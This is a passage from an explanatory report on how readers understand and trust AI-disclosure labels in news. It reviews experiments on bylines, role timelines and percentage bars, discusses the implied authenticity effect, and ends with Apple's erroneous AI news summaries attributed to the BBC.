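| Chatbot | Most informative, but hardest to understand | No shift that stood out |

The role timeline caused the larger error. When the article was mostly human-made, the odds that a reader rated it nearer the AI end of the scale were roughly 3.5 to 5 times as high with this design as with the other three. The sample was small, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost none to more than tenfold. One participant said the icons give "the idea that the roles are done half half". A robot icon next to a person icon suggests equal contributions, even if the AI wrote only the headline.

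Readers of the role timeline also attributed more of the fact-checking to AI than readers of the other labels did, in both versions of the articles. Neither of the researchers' prompts asked ChatGPT to check facts. On a newspaper's site, this mistake could matter more than being wrong about who typed the sentences, because readers who think a machine checked the facts may not realise that a person is responsible for them.

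The task timeline's effect is less certain. The odds that a reader credited humans with more of the work were between two and three times as high with the timeline as with the text notice or the chatbot, but the margins of error include no difference. Most of the timeline's five stages sound like ordinary newsroom work, which could plausibly make a journalist seem to have done more than they did.

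The role timeline was therefore among the designs that readers found clearest, but it also misled them most. A newspaper that asked its readers only which label they found clear might well choose it. Kusters and colleagues conclude that the text notice was the least effective, but participants' ratings of how well each of the four designs showed who had contributed what did not differ reliably. The text notice did explain the steps poorly, and participants disliked it, complaining that it looked like a legal disclaimer. A newspaper that only wants to avoid giving a false impression could still reasonably use it.

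Repetition may also have made the task easier than it would be on a real site. Each participant saw every version of an article four times, each time with a different label, so a reader who understood one label could remember the answer when the next appeared.

### What a byline with AI in it means to readers

Some newsrooms credit AI in the byline, which takes up no extra space and is where readers already look for a name. Steve Bien-Aimé, Alyssa Appelman and two colleagues tested five bylines on 269 American adults, who all read the same lightly edited Associated Press story about the safety of the sweetener aspartame. The bylines credited a staff writer alone, a staff writer with an AI "tool", a staff writer with AI "assistance", a staff writer with AI "collaboration", or AI alone.

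*Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) reports that readers had to guess who had done what from the three joint bylines. Some thought the AI had written most of the story and a person had tidied it up. Others thought a person had written it and used AI to check facts or improve the wording. One imagined a journalist typing in a few keywords while the AI pulled together text from the internet. Even when the byline credited AI alone, many assumed a person had guided the AI or edited the story.

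The byline "staff writer" did not reassure people either, because some suspected that the newsroom had left out a name to hide an AI author. In the University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved*, Appelman said that people "will fill in the gaps" when a newsroom is unclear about what AI did. People who knew more about how the media work were more likely to think that AI had done most of the writing, so teaching readers about journalism would not necessarily help them interpret these bylines.

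None of the five bylines contained a person's name, so the experiment gives only limited evidence about how readers would understand a newspaper byline such as "By Anna Smith, with an AI tool". A name might show readers who is responsible without making it any clearer how much of the work the machine did.

Older research on automated news focused more on whether readers found the stories credible than on how they thought the stories were made. The University of Florida's *AI Research Shows Automated Journalism More Trusted When Paired With Human Touch* describes two studies by Frank Waddell in which readers found stories by a journalist with AI assistance the most credible.

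Some readers in the byline study thought people had helped make a story credited "by AI", which is hard to reconcile with other research on short labels. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) summarised that research for the EU's work on labelling in *Understanding AI transparency*, and reported that a plain "AI-generated" label often leads people to assume that AI wrote everything, even when it didn't. The difference may come from the method, because the byline study asked people to explain in their own words how the story was made. That question invites them to imagine a process, which somebody scrolling past a label has no reason to do.

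A longer label can still leave readers guessing what the AI did. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 34 readers, used a one-line notice for light AI use that described a tool used "to add an extra layer to the editing process" just before publication. That could mean a spell-check or a rewrite. The detailed notice for light use explained that AI had helped to structure the article, refine the language and suggest facts to check, and that a journalist had reviewed and approved everything. It also gave an email address for reporting errors, the only item in either notice that a reader could act on. Whether readers trusted the notices is a separate question from whether they understood them.

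### Percentages, levels and marked passages

Several readers in these studies asked for something between a bare label and a paragraph of explanation. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) presents sketches of six designs suggested by the same 34 readers: a notice with the key steps highlighted, an "i" button that opens the details, a single statement covering the whole outlet, a bar showing the AI's share, a stamp for responsible use, and a label for articles made without AI. The paper doesn't report a test of whether other readers understand these designs.

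The bar showing the AI's share looks the most precise, but it may be the easiest to misread. In Prajod's sketch, the bar is labelled "70% human 30% AI", next to a line explaining that AI was used in the final editorial layer. The 30% could refer to the words, the hours or the ideas. On the swimming pool page, a 60-word AI summary above a 540-word article makes the text 10% AI by word count, although someone who reads only the summary sees only AI text.

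Another version of the idea shades part of a picture of a page, such as 30% of it for a 30% AI contribution. Readers could easily take the shaded area for the passage the model wrote, even if the designer only meant to show the amount.

Readers also seem to treat the percentage of AI writing as a measure of the author's effort. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), researchers told readers what proportion of a text AI had written and collected their reasons for changing their opinion of it. A common complaint, made in 103 responses, was that the author had not done the work. Of these, 77 came from readers who had been told that AI wrote half or more, though that count depends partly on how many of the notices gave a figure of 50% or higher. An author who spent a day checking a model's draft would get a high AI percentage and little credit for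 the checking.

A share also doesn't show which part of a text the AI wrote. Russell and colleagues found AI-generated replies in the advice column *Dear Annie*, which prints a reader's letter followed by the columnist's answer. If the two were of equal length, "half AI" would be a fair summary of such a column, but it wouldn't tell readers that the AI wrote the advice. The two versions of the articles in the Kusters experiment pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The model wrote the headline in the mostly human version and was given only the headline in the mostly AI version.

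Labels on individual passages avoid this problem. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) describes what happened to each paragraph's wording and structure, how it was produced, and how it was reviewed. These descriptions would distinguish a paragraph that a person wrote and AI edited from one that AI wrote and an expert checked, or one that AI wrote and nobody revised. The ai-disclosure attribute is less exact because its value "ai-generated" can cover both checked and unchecked text. The newspaper would still have to add the name of the company that supplied each part.

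Three separate facts per paragraph may be more than most people will read. In *Transparency is More Than a Label* (Cools, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch focus group participant suggested a simpler scheme with three levels: fully AI-generated, partly AI-assisted, and lightly AI-augmented. The researchers ran three groups of seven people each in the summer of 2024, showed them AI-made news items about politics and sport, and asked what they would want to know.

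The participants wanted the notice where the author, date and place already appear. One proposed putting "AI-generated" at the start of the text, where a Dutch paper prints "Amsterdam". Others wanted contrasting colours, a watermark or an official seal. These are the preferences of 21 people who had just been told that everything in front of them was AI-made. A reader who asks for three levels may still be unable to tell "assisted" from "augmented" on a real page, and the byline experiment gives good reason to expect such confusion.

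### Which uses of AI deserve a label

Readers seem willing to let newspapers leave minor uses of AI, such as correcting commas, unlabelled. In the Dutch groups, one participant thought that polishing text or verifying sources might not need a notice, but that asking a model for the latest news about Ukraine's president and posting the result straight away was "something else". Another pointed out that text can pass through an AI tool and still be the writer's own words.

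Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, tested where people draw the line. In August 2025 they gave each of 727 Americans one short description of a piece of writing made with AI and asked whether the writer needed to disclose it, yes or no. Some participants imagined themselves as the reader and others as the writer. The descriptions varied in four ways:

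- whether the writer could have produced similar work without AI
- how much effort the writer put in
- whether the writer steered the AI or let it take the lead
- whether the AI's text went into the final version almost unchanged

Effort made no detectable difference, which is surprising given the complaints about lazy authors in the percentage study. Both findings could hold if people think less of a writer who made no effort but don't believe that effort decides whether there is something to disclose. The other three factors mattered. Readers' odds of calling disclosure necessary were about 2.6 times as high when the AI's text was used almost unchanged, and about 70% lower when the writer had steered the AI closely.

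Writers saw less need for disclosure than readers, and the gap was widest when the writer had let the AI lead. In that case, the odds of calling disclosure necessary were about 80% lower for participants in the writer's position than for those in the reader's. When the writer had steered the AI closely, Fang and colleagues' model implies almost no gap, as long as the other three factors stay at their low settings.

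A staff member who generates fifty summaries at once in WordPress has let the AI lead the writing and used its text unchanged. Readers would most want a label on these summaries, but the staff member would be least likely to think of adding one. A label that the software adds automatically doesn't depend on the staff member's judgement.

The purpose of the writing, whether a job application, a tutorial or a short story, also made no reliable difference. But the subject mattered a great deal to the Dutch participants, who wanted fuller explanations for political news than for an article on volleyball. In the Kusters study, 13 of the 32 people also thought labels mattered more for high-impact stories. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Fang and colleagues' result, because their examples didn't include a news story.

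### The BBC's label and the problem of too many labels

The BBC has been trying out a label on its live sport pages with the heading "How we used AI". Readers can see from "we" that the BBC is responsible for what the tool did, and "how" leads them to expect an account of the work, whereas "AI-generated" only classifies the result. On the swimming pool page, the same heading would suit the newspaper's own summary. Above a chatbot run by Taboola, readers would not know whether "we" meant the newspaper or Taboola.

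The BBC dropped the sparkle icon from the design. Many apps use a sparkle on buttons that start an AI tool, so a reader could take one beside a match report as an offer to summarise it. Kusters and colleagues chose the sparkle for their task timeline as a neutral sign that people already connect with AI, but nine of their 32 participants did not notice that hovering over the icons gave more information. One of the Dutch participants doubted anybody would notice a tiny fourth logo beside three social media icons. The European Commission's tests of its own icons also favoured versions that included a word.

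A live page is hard to label if a model writes some of its dozens of short updates and journalists write the rest. One label at the top would not show which updates the model wrote. A label on every machine-written update would, but somebody following a whole match would see it again and again. The BBC's audiences thought that marking every small use of AI would make labels meaningless.

Other researchers have similar worries. Kusters and colleagues compare AI labels with cookie banners, which people learn to click away. Cools and colleagues relate their participants' doubts to "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring anything that looks like an advertisement or a routine notice. Prajod adds that readers may take a long notice as proof of openness without reading it, which would serve the publisher better than the reader. These fears are reasonable, but each participant saw the labels in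 a single session, so the experiments can't show how readers respond after seeing the same line every day for a year.

A label only on substantial uses, with a fuller explanation one click away, could satisfy both the BBC's audiences and the readers who asked for more detail. Several of Prajod's readers suggested some version of the "i" button. But more than a quarter of people in a laboratory, with the label in front of them and a questionnaire to fill in, overlooked the details behind the icons, and a larger share will probably overlook them on a phone. A newspaper should therefore put whatever readers most need to know, such as the fact that nobody has checked a summary, in the text that is visible without a click.

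A threshold also makes unlabelled articles ambiguous. Once the newspaper stops labelling small uses of AI, an article with no label may be entirely human work or may have had its grammar corrected by a model. The "No AI used" label that some readers proposed would distinguish the two, but it would be as easy to misuse as the value "none" in the ai-disclosure attribute.

### Labels on a page with several makers

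Participants in these experiments saw one text at a time, with at most one label or byline, so it was clear which text the label described. None of the experiments showed people a page whose parts came from different companies. On the pool page, if the newspaper prints "AI-generated" between the summary and the reporter's first paragraph, some readers will attach it to the summary and others to the article, and studies of single articles can't be used to predict how many will do each.

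The questionnaires also offered only two kinds of maker. Participants in the Kusters study divided the work between a journalist and an AI, and as far as they knew, both belonged to the same newsroom. Someone looking at a teaser for pool covers would have to choose among the newspaper, the advertiser, the company that runs the widget, and the maker of the model. They could understand that a machine wrote the teaser and still think the machine was the newspaper's.

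We can't assume that results for one label hold for a page with five. A second label could help, because the contrast between "Written by our reporter" and "AI summary, not checked" makes each easier to understand, but it could equally train readers to skip both. Kusters and colleagues also had no group that answered the questions without seeing a label, so even for a single article their experiment can rank the four designs but can't show how much any of them improved on a reader's unaided guess.

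Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing the pool page with a single footer notice to one group, with a label on each part to a second, and with no labels to a third. They could ask readers, for each part, whether a person or a model wrote it, which company produced it, and whom they would contact about a mistake. Counting the wrong answers would show whether labels on each part are worth the clutter. The page should include the summary from the reader's browser, because the most natural guess, that the newspaper wrote it, is always wrong.

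## Whether more detailed disclosure raises or lowers trust

A reader can fully understand an AI notice and trust the article less because of it. A newspaper that discloses its use of AI to earn trust can lose some instead, which researchers call the transparency dilemma. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a fuller explanation restores that trust.

### One line against a full paragraph

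*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, the laboratory experiment with 34 readers, tested this directly. Each participant read twelve short news articles, half about politics and half about lifestyle, in three sessions of four. The researchers made every article with ChatGPT from reports by outlets such as the BBC and CNN. The model only tweaked the original report for light AI use, but wrote a new article from it for heavy use.

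The first session had no notices. Of the other two sessions, one involved light AI use and one involved heavy use. In both, one group saw one-line notices and the other group saw detailed ones. The one-line notice for heavy use was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed version described what the tool had drafted and added that human editors had reviewed the result.

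The researchers recruited 40 people around a research campus, but six later said they had missed or not read a notice that the instructions told everyone to read. The other 34 rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, which gave a trust score between 3 and 15. After each article they could spend a token to see which news organisation's report it was based on. At the end of each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

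| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in the outlet | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Readers who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed notice lowered trust scores only for lifestyle articles. It seems to have affected subscriptions more, especially after heavy AI use, when only four of 18 people (22%) would subscribe. That was the only statistically significant fall in subscriptions.

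Notices affected readers' ratings and actions differently, most clearly for political articles. Readers gave these articles almost the same score whatever the notice, but checked the source of 37% of them without a notice and 54% with a detailed one. The researchers had planned to treat checking as a sign of distrust, but the interviews don't fully support that. More people said they had spent a token to check a source out of interest (22) than mentioned trust (19), and eight had spent one because it was the last article. Trust mattered more for subscriptions, with 20 people giving a lack of it as a reason for refusing.

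About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed notice, although it was associated with the fewest subscriptions. They may have approved of the newspaper's openness while disliking what they learned from the notice.

The session without notices always came first, so some of the change could come from tiredness or from getting used to the tokens. Comparing the one-line group with the detailed group avoids this problem, but both groups were very small.

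### What a short notice does to attention

*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports eye-tracking results that appear to come from the same sessions. Both papers describe 40 recruits, six of them excluded for missing a notice, and include the same remark by a reader about whether their mother would understand the wording. The second paper therefore can't independently confirm the first, but it adds eye-tracking data from the 30 people with complete recordings.

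Readers with a one-line notice looked at the page about 19% longer than readers with a detailed one, and their eyes made about 18% more jumps from point to point. They didn't rate the reading as more demanding on a questionnaire, and their pupils, which widen with mental effort, stayed the same size.

Prajod and colleagues attribute this to an information gap. A reader who learns only that AI added "an extra layer" to the editing may search the article for signs of what it did. The difference in reading time was largest for lightly edited articles, which were easier to read than the others, so difficult prose can't explain it. But a one-line notice reliably increased reading time over no notice only for lifestyle articles.

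The result may also have come from the detailed group. Those readers had more text to read but spent slightly less time on the page than people who saw no notice. The promise that a journalist had approved everything may have reassured them, or they may have skipped the notice and skimmed the article. Nobody checked the swimming pool summary, so the slower, more suspicious reading that followed a one-line notice would be useful there.

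A label can also change how people look at something. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces, some with true labels and some with false ones. Labelled faces drew more but shorter glances, with no increase in total viewing time. Participants' brain responses varied with the label but did not clearly differ between real and generated faces, so viewers had little chance of noticing a false label.

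### An experiment in which detail helped

Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about detail. Trusting News, which helps newsrooms build trust, and a University of Minnesota researcher tested labels on a roughly representative sample of Americans. Some participants saw no label or one stating that no AI was used. Others saw "AI was used", alone or with up to three additions: how the newsroom used it, that a person reviewed the result, and why the newsroom chose it.

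Among people who saw an AI label, confidence in the news organisation rose with each added detail. But it was still highest among people who saw no label or the "no AI" label.

Differences in wording may explain part of the conflict with *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*. The detailed notices in the laboratory were long and included phrases such as "responsible innovation in journalism", which readers could take for public relations. The one-line notice for light AI use was so vague that some readers may not have noticed much AI use. The American labels added plain facts one at a time. The American study deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether to explain how a newsroom used AI, because it changed one thing at a time and drew on a broader public.

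Trusting News also asked readers of ten newsrooms about notices on real stories. After reading the notice, 42% were less likely to trust the story and 30% were more likely. The respondents had chosen to fill in a survey about AI. They were mostly older and highly educated, and probably held stronger views than most people.

In the controlled tests, the effect on trust depended on how AI was used. Notices about transcribing interviews or analysing documents lowered trust in the organisation by a small but reliable amount. The drops for drafting and summarising stories could have been due to chance, and notices about translation made almost no difference. The tests of summaries and translations named real outlets, USA Today and Swiss Info, so the outlets' reputations may have softened the reaction.

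Placement may matter as much as wording. More than 80% of people noticed a disclosure at the bottom of the article or in the sidebar, but only 44% noticed one that appeared when they moved the pointer over a label. Trusting News suggests a clickable notice as a possible "happy medium" that avoids unwanted attention. A newspaper that adopted it for that reason would protect its reputation by making the notice easier to miss.

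### How much trust a label costs

The most reliable estimate comes from a larger, simpler experiment. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on what looked like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a line stating that ChatGPT had generated the report.

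The label lowered the article's average accuracy rating by 0.163 on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also made people slightly less interested in learning more about the policy, but it did not change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation.

A loss this small is hard to detect in a laboratory. If people's ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

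*n* ≈ 16 × (1 ÷ 0.163)² ≈ 600

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* had 16 people in one group and 18 in the other. It collected several ratings from each person, which helps, but it was still too small to establish that a one-line notice doesn't lower trust.

Wang and colleagues gave about half of their participants a short introduction to generative AI before the article. They had expected this to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Their figures imply a loss of about 0.24 points without the introduction and 0.08 with it. The researchers suggest that unfamiliarity caused part of the penalty, since more than half of the people they asked in mid-2024 had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If so, the penalty should shrink as people get used to the technology.

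The evidence from Trusting News only partly supports that hope. Frequent users of AI reacted better to the notices, but 31% of respondents under 35 were "much less likely" to trust the story, compared with 20% of those aged 55 or over.

Lower trust doesn't necessarily make a text less influential. *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost ten percentage points on average. Labelling the messages as written by AI or by a human expert made no difference to this effect, although most people believed the label. A reader might therefore rate the pool summary as less accurate because of its label and still rely on it to plan a year without swimming.

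#### When the share of AI text rises

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* tested something closer to marking each part of a page. Each of its 261 Japanese participants read four texts from a set that included thank-you letters, a news report and a passage from a novel. After rating a text's author, they learned what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, from 0% to 100%, and saw those sentences highlighted. They then rated the author again.

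Trust in the author fell further as the percentage rose. It fell more for messages to other people, such as letters of thanks, than for factual descriptions, such as the news report. Participants who knew more about AI were more forgiving.

AI had generated all the texts, and the researchers had chosen the highlighted sentences at random, so the change in trust must have come from the disclosure. One participant who was told that 0% of the text was AI-generated praised the supposed author as "very intelligent, capable, and sincere". The design probably exaggerates the change, though, because people who rate the same author twice, with only a disclosure in between, can easily guess what change the researchers expect. Participants never rated separate sentences, so the results don't show whether they trusted the unmarked ones more.

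### The BBC's tests of provenance information

The BBC tested notices with a different purpose, to show where a picture came from and how journalists had checked it. *Does provenance build trust?* (Monday and Strappelli, 2024), by two BBC designers, describes a panel of Content Credentials that readers could open beneath pictures and videos in some BBC Verify stories.

The BBC's quantitative research found that the panel had a mostly neutral effect on trust, with some increases, including among people who don't normally use the BBC. Monday and Strappelli also report a trial in which 83% of 1,200 people said they trusted the media more after seeing the credentials.

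The 83% is much weaker evidence than the neutral result. People chose whether to take part, and those who open a provenance panel and then answer questions about it probably already like the idea. They also reported their own change of mind by answering a multiple-choice question, and there was no comparison group. A newspaper should plan for roughly no change among its own readers.

The panel also led people to trust all three kinds of pictures equally. Without it, they trusted pictures sent in by the public most, then stock images, then editorial images. Monday and Strappelli don't explain whether trust fell for the most trusted pictures or rose for the others. Equal trust is a good result only if the pictures are equally trustworthy. A swimmer's phone picture that nobody has checked should not gain the same trust as one that the picture desk has traced to its source.

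### What a label does to the parts without one

Labelling one part of a page may also change how readers judge the rest. The implied authenticity effect is the tendency to assume that unlabelled content is human-made or checked because other content has a label. On the pool page, a reader who sees "AI summary" at the top might conclude that a person wrote the teaser for pool covers. The idea comes from research on fact-checking, where warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe false headlines without a warning.

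In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested for this effect on 877 German Instagram users. Everyone saw twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, and judged whether the event in each post had really happened. Some participants saw no labels. For the others, three of the six AI pictures had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

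Either label lowered belief in the picture it was attached to by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in pictures without a label rose by 0.019, about one-fifth as much. If these two figures held at any level of coverage, and labels reached a share *c* of all AI pictures, the average change in belief in AI pictures would be:

change = −0.091 × *c* + 0.019 × (1 − *c*)

This is negative when *c* is above about 17%, meaning that people are fooled less often overall. Real coverage is higher but patchy. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit in which four social media platforms labelled 61% of test uploads with standard AI marks and 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of labelling, because the more reliably a platform labels its content, the more people will take a missing label to mean that the content isn't AI-made.

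The rise was also larger for real photographs (0.024) than for unlabelled AI pictures (0.011, which could be due to chance), but Pawelczyk and colleagues had too few participants to be sure of that difference. If the difference exists, much of the effect is harmless, because readers would mainly be gaining confidence in real photographs.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found a total effect close to zero and attributed this to two reactions that cancelled out. Seeing labelled pictures made people assume that later unlabelled ones were more authentic, but it also made them more suspicious in general.

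The effect is therefore probably real but small, and it can disappear when a label makes people warier of everything. All three studies used social media posts or political images, which people see as separate items. The parts of a newspaper's web page share a name and a design, so a label on one may affect the others more strongly, in either direction.

Composite pages have another difficulty because they always mix human and machine writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes earlier research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust suspected AI text mainly when they believe they are looking at such a mixture.

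Readers won't necessarily trust part of a page that has no label. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people read comments that carried one of four source labels or none. Average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human, 2.88 for those labelled as AI, and 2.71 for those with no label. Participants may have been suspicious of text with no stated source. Each of them saw only one kind of label, though, so the study can't show how a label on one part of a page affects trust in an unlabelled part beside it.

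In the fact-checking research, adding "Verified" labels to true headlines removed the unwanted effect, because people no longer had to guess what a missing warning meant. The newspaper could likewise print "Written by our reporter" above the article and "Advertiser's text, origin unknown" above the teasers.

### The case that disclosure punishes honest publishers

Suppose two local papers publish the same AI summary of the council's vote, but only one labels it, and readers trust that paper less. It has lost trust only for being honest. Russell and colleagues found that few newspapers disclose their AI text.

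The research on disclosure supports much of this complaint. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, even among people who already suspected it, and made the work seem less legitimate. LeeYouk, citing the same experiments, reports that people lost trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a law requiring everybody to disclose can't prevent this loss of trust.

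The penalty also changes what people are willing to disclose. LeeYouk interviewed a producer of finance content who used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout. The producer had never disclosed these edits, partly for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past it. LeeYouk then built a tool that lets creators mark exactly which part of a picture AI changed and explain why. In a test with 15 creators and 15 viewers, creators said the tool helped them explain their choices precisely. Viewers often approved of a disclosure without trusting what the picture showed.

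Suspicion of AI can also hurt publishers who don't use it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photo or a similar AI-generated image. Many people thought the real photo was AI-generated. Those who believed the image was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality about ten percentage points lower, and fewer of them wanted its newsletter, even when the photo was real. These beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI. Labels reduced the penalties modestly, which gives honest publishers at least one reason to use them.

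#### Why lower trust can be right

The reply to the honest publisher is that trust should depend on reliability, and a summary nobody has read is less reliable than one an editor has checked. The label gave readers relevant information, and they used it. On this view, readers trust the labeled newspaper the right amount but put too much trust in a rival that doesn't label its AI summaries, and the remedy would be to reveal the rival's use of AI.

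In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested labels on 1,354 people, using true and false claims with either human-made or AI-generated pictures. Labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI pictures, as intended, but also made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI pictures. An honest publisher could call this proof that labels are unfair.

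A label can reasonably lower trust even in accurate text, because readers usually can't tell which claims are true. If 3% of a newspaper's checked summaries contain an error and 10% of its unchecked ones do, a reader should be 97% confident in a checked summary and 90% confident in an unchecked one. That seven-point drop also applies to the nine in ten unchecked summaries that are correct.

Labels can also change people's beliefs in ways that are harder to justify. In the same experiment, labels made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures, although a real photograph can easily accompany a false claim. The Debrief reported on an experiment in which more than 400 people judged social media posts about science. An AI label made correct posts less credible and false posts more credible. If readers had been adjusting sensibly to a less reliable source, they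 would have trusted both kinds less.

### How to tell a penalty from a correction

An experiment that only asks whether trust fell can't settle the dispute. It also needs to know how far trust should have fallen:

unfair penalty = fall in readers' confidence − real rise in the error rate

Researchers could show people the pool page with a summary by the reporter, a model's summary that an editor had checked, or a model's summary that nobody had checked. Half of the summaries would contain a mistake. Some participants would see the correct label and others would see none. Participants would estimate the chance, out of 100, that a summary of that kind gets its main fact right, instead of choosing a point on a five-point scale. A drop in that estimate could be compared with an error rate, unlike a drop of 0.163 on the five-point scale.

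Suppose the newspaper's real error rates are 3% for the reporter's summaries, 4% for checked AI summaries and 10% for unchecked ones, and that readers lower their estimates of accuracy by 12 points whenever they see the letters "AI". The error rates justify a drop of only seven points for unchecked summaries and one point for checked ones, so readers mark down unchecked summaries by five points too many and checked summaries by 11 too many. Equal drops for both would show that readers were reacting to the letters and ignoring the rest of the label.

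The researchers could also compare confidence in accurate summaries with confidence in wrong ones. If a label prompts people to read carefully or open the article, this gap should widen. If it only attaches a stigma, confidence in both should fall together. The pages would need to let people check the summaries, as the tokens did in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, because readers can't tell from a label alone whether a summary is accurate.

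The researchers don't need error rates to judge whether a change in trust in the reporter's article is justified, because the article is equally accurate whether or not the box above it has an AI label. Any loss of trust in the article is therefore unfair to the reporter. A gain would be equally unfounded, unless readers had previously suspected that a model wrote the article. The researchers should also ask about trust in the teaser, where a gain would be due to the implied authenticity effect.

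To apply the results, a newspaper would first have to measure its own error rate. An editor could check 200 published summaries against their articles. If 20 were wrong, the rate would be 10%, give or take about four points, and the newspaper could print it beside the label.

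## Apple's news summaries and the blame that fell on the BBC

A newspaper can't count the mistakes in the summaries a phone generates from its news alerts, because the newspaper never sees the summaries. In December 2024 Apple's software generated a summary that put a false headline under the BBC's name, and Apple took about a month to withdraw the feature for news.

### What appeared on the phone

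News apps usually send alerts to a reader's phone one headline at a time. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's newer devices, combines several missed alerts into one notification and shortens each headline to a few words. For example, if a local newspaper's app sends three alerts in an afternoon, one of them reading "Council votes to close swimming pool for a year of repairs", the reader might see a single notification that evening that begins "Council closes swimming pool".

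The feature had been available in the UK for only a few days when, according to the BBC, it produced a notification headed "BBC News" whose first item was "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione had been arrested for the murder of Brian Thompson, the head of a US health insurance company. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had published no such story. The other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, which probably made the false one easier to believe.

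In November, a summary of New York Times alerts had included the words "Netanyahu arrested", when the story was about the International Criminal Court issuing a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The BBC could not verify a screenshot of the summary, and the New York Times declined to comment. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes two more false summaries, both from 3 January 2025. The first said Littler was the world darts champion when he had only won his semi-final. A few hours later, some users of the BBC Sport app read that the "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the original story seems to have been about a Brazilian player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva.

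In all these cases the software kept the subject of the story but got the event or the person wrong. Readers would have known that something had failed if the sentences had been garbled, but these were short, fluent headlines like the ones news organisations send every day.

### Two icons and one name

The notification showed the BBC app's icon, which Gizmodo noted was still appearing next to Apple's summaries in January. It also had a small symbol that Apple put on grouped notifications to show that its software had summarised them. Readers who knew the symbol could work out that Apple's model had written the words, but anyone else saw the BBC's icon and name and had good reason to think the BBC had written the alert.

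The more prominent mark therefore identified the BBC, which had not written the sentence. Gizmodo suggested that Apple replace the app's icon whenever its software summarised an alert. That would have fixed the false attribution, but readers also need to know whose alerts the software summarised. A label such as "Apple's summary of three BBC alerts" would identify both the summariser and the source.

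The original alerts, with correct headlines, were still on the phone, and the BBC published a screenshot of three of them. But readers had no reason to look at the originals unless they suspected a mistake.

The BBC also had no way to correct the mistake. When an editor corrects a story, everyone who opens it afterwards gets the new version. But Apple's summaries depended on which alerts a phone had received and which ones the reader had missed, so the BBC thought most people's summaries were probably unique. Nobody at the BBC could look up what its readers had seen. The Netanyahu summary became public because a journalist at ProPublica, a US investigative news site, pointed it out on the social network Bluesky. Readers could report a bad summary on their device, but Apple did not disclose how many had.

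### From a complaint to a suspension

The BBC complained to Apple and asked it to fix the problem. A spokesperson told BBC News that audiences had to be able to trust anything "published in our name", including notifications. Apple declined to comment publicly, and the BBC got no reply until January. Meanwhile, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to drop the feature, saying that false information attributed to a news outlet damages the outlet's credibility.

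Apple first responded by promising a software update "in the coming weeks" to make clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text, and it encouraged users to report summaries they didn't expect. Critics thought this fell short. A clearer label would have helped readers blame Apple rather than the BBC for the Mangione headline, but they would still have read the false claim that he had shot himself.

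In mid-January, after another mistake in a summary of Washington Post alerts, Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes Apple describing the summaries as "temporarily unavailable" while it worked on improvements. The change reached the general public at the end of the month in iOS 18.3. According to Apple's release notes, reprinted by MacRumors (2025), all remaining summaries, such as those of group chats, would be marked by italic text as well as the symbol.

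These accounts come mostly from the BBC, which was reporting on its own complaint. But Apple never disputed the errors, and its decision to suspend the feature is hard to explain if the mistakes were rare or invented. The accounts contain no figures on how many readers believed the false headlines or thought less of the BBC because of them.

### The return of the summaries

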